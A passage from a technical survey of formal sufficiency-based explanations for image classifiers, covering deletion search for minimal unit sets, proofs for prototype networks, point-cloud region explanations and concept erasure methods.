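| 1 to 8 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | drops 5 to 8 |
| 1 to 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, then single units | drops 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2,3}, {4}, then single units | drops 3 |
| 2, 4 | {2}, {4} | stops |

The final set is locally minimal, or "1-minimal", because dropping any single unit changes the label. For M units, the search takes roughly M log M runs in good cases and up to M² in bad ones.

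For networks with a single linear layer after the last feature maps, Khadka and colleagues test each map only once and claim the same guarantee. The claim fails when some maps count against the label. Suppose three maps contribute 2, 2 and −3 to the predicted label's lead over its only rival. Dropping either of the first two maps would turn the lead of 1 into −1, so the algorithm keeps both. It then drops the third. Either of the first two would now be enough alone, but the algorithm does not test them again.

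A patch token also contains information from outside its square of the photograph, because earlier layers have already exchanged information between the tokens. The method always keeps the class token, which collects information from the whole image. A few tokens can therefore preserve the label even if the corresponding squares would not.

To draw a heatmap, the method weights each kept unit by how much the label's score falls without it. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the score for vision transformers fell by an average of 8% when only the highlighted content remained, compared with 14% for the next-best heatmap method. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the heatmaps' overlap with regions that radiologists had marked was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the next-best method, but about 69% of the highlighted area still lay outside those regions. Khadka and colleagues do not report how many units their explanations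 keep, although the method is meant to find small sets.

### Proofs from distances to prototypes

A prototype network compares regions of an image with prototypes, which are vectors taken from training images. For each prototype, it records the highest similarity to any region, and a linear layer turns these similarities into label scores. The network's built-in explanation is a list of the most similar prototypes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a list can fit two different predictions. In its example, a network uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

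| Prototype | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal | Similarity, image A | Similarity, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In both images, the royal beak is the most similar prototype, with a value of 8. Both images also score 115 for "royal", but image A scores 47 for "emperor" while image B scores 137.

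An abductive latent explanation fixes the distances between certain regions and prototypes. The other distances may take any geometrically possible value. If a region is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the triangle inequality puts the region between 4 and 6 from the second. These limits on the distances also limit the similarities, and therefore the label scores. If the predicted label still has the highest score in the worst case, this proves without a solver that the fixed distances are sufficient for the prediction.

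The algorithm adds pairs of regions and prototypes until the proof succeeds, then removes every pair the proof doesn't need. On CIFAR-10, the explanations averaged 8.7 pairs. On photographs from 200 bird species, correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average and wrong ones needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues concede that explanations with thousands of pairs are too large for people to understand. The distance limits are often loose, so a more exact proof might need fewer pairs.

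*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) extends proofs of this kind to networks without prototypes, using the neurons just before the last linear layer as the units of explanation. If every neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, one can calculate the worst case for each rival label directly, as for the linear classifiers in earlier sections. This condition excludes most current networks, because a ReLU's output has no upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from samples, which would turn the proof into a statistical claim. They also acknowledge that single neurons rarely correspond to features that people recognise.

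### Regions of a point cloud

A point cloud describes a 3D object, such as a chair, as a set of points on its surface. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) groups neighbouring points into 16 or 40 regions per object. It replaces each region outside the explanation with a random patch from other training objects, scaled and moved to fit the gap. A set of regions is sufficient if the probability that the label stays the same is at least a chosen threshold. The program estimates this probability by sampling, and usually stops once a confidence bound shows whether it is above or below the threshold.

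A solver picks the next set to test based on the results so far. When a set fails, the program rules out all its subsets, and when one passes, it searches only for smaller sets. When the solver has no candidates left, the smallest passing set found is supposed to have minimum size. Ruling out subsets again assumes monotonicity, which can fail for probabilistic sufficiency, so a subset of a failed set might have passed.

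On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models in 40 classes, the explanations preserved one classifier's label on 87% of random replacements, compared with 66% for the best of four rule-based methods. On another collection, ShapeNet, the figures were 95.0% and 94.8%. Xing and Lagniez limit their claims to the chosen regions and replacements and do not present the explanations as causal evidence.

### Shorter explanations and the meaning of the units

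Larger units can make the search much easier. With 16 regions and explanations of at most six regions, there are only 14,892 sets to consider, whereas even a small MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels. But larger units can also outnumber pixels, as in the bird network, which has 98,000 pairs compared with the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph.

An explanation can also be short because each unit contains a lot. The word "harbour" is shorter than a list of 300 pixels, but it stands for a direction that can combine water, cranes, ships and grey sky. If the classifier responds only to the water, {harbour} may still pass the test. The regions of a point cloud don't have this problem because they have no names and consist of exactly the points shown.

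Concepts are the hardest units to remove separately, and the choice of erasure method affects the results much as the choice of fill does for pixels. Canizales and colleagues dropped SPLiCE, which rebuilds each embedding from a few concept vectors, for VGG19 because it often changed the network's label before any concept was erased. LEACE, which prevents linear classifiers from detecting an erased concept, yielded no abductive explanations in the four main groups within the limits on time and size. None of the three erasure methods gave the best coverage in every case.

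One could test a concept explanation by editing photographs. If {harbour} is supposed to be sufficient for "ship", the classifier should still predict "ship" when someone changes the rest of the scene but keeps the harbour. If the prediction changes, the vector for "harbour" probably includes more than harbours, or the erasure left other evidence behind.
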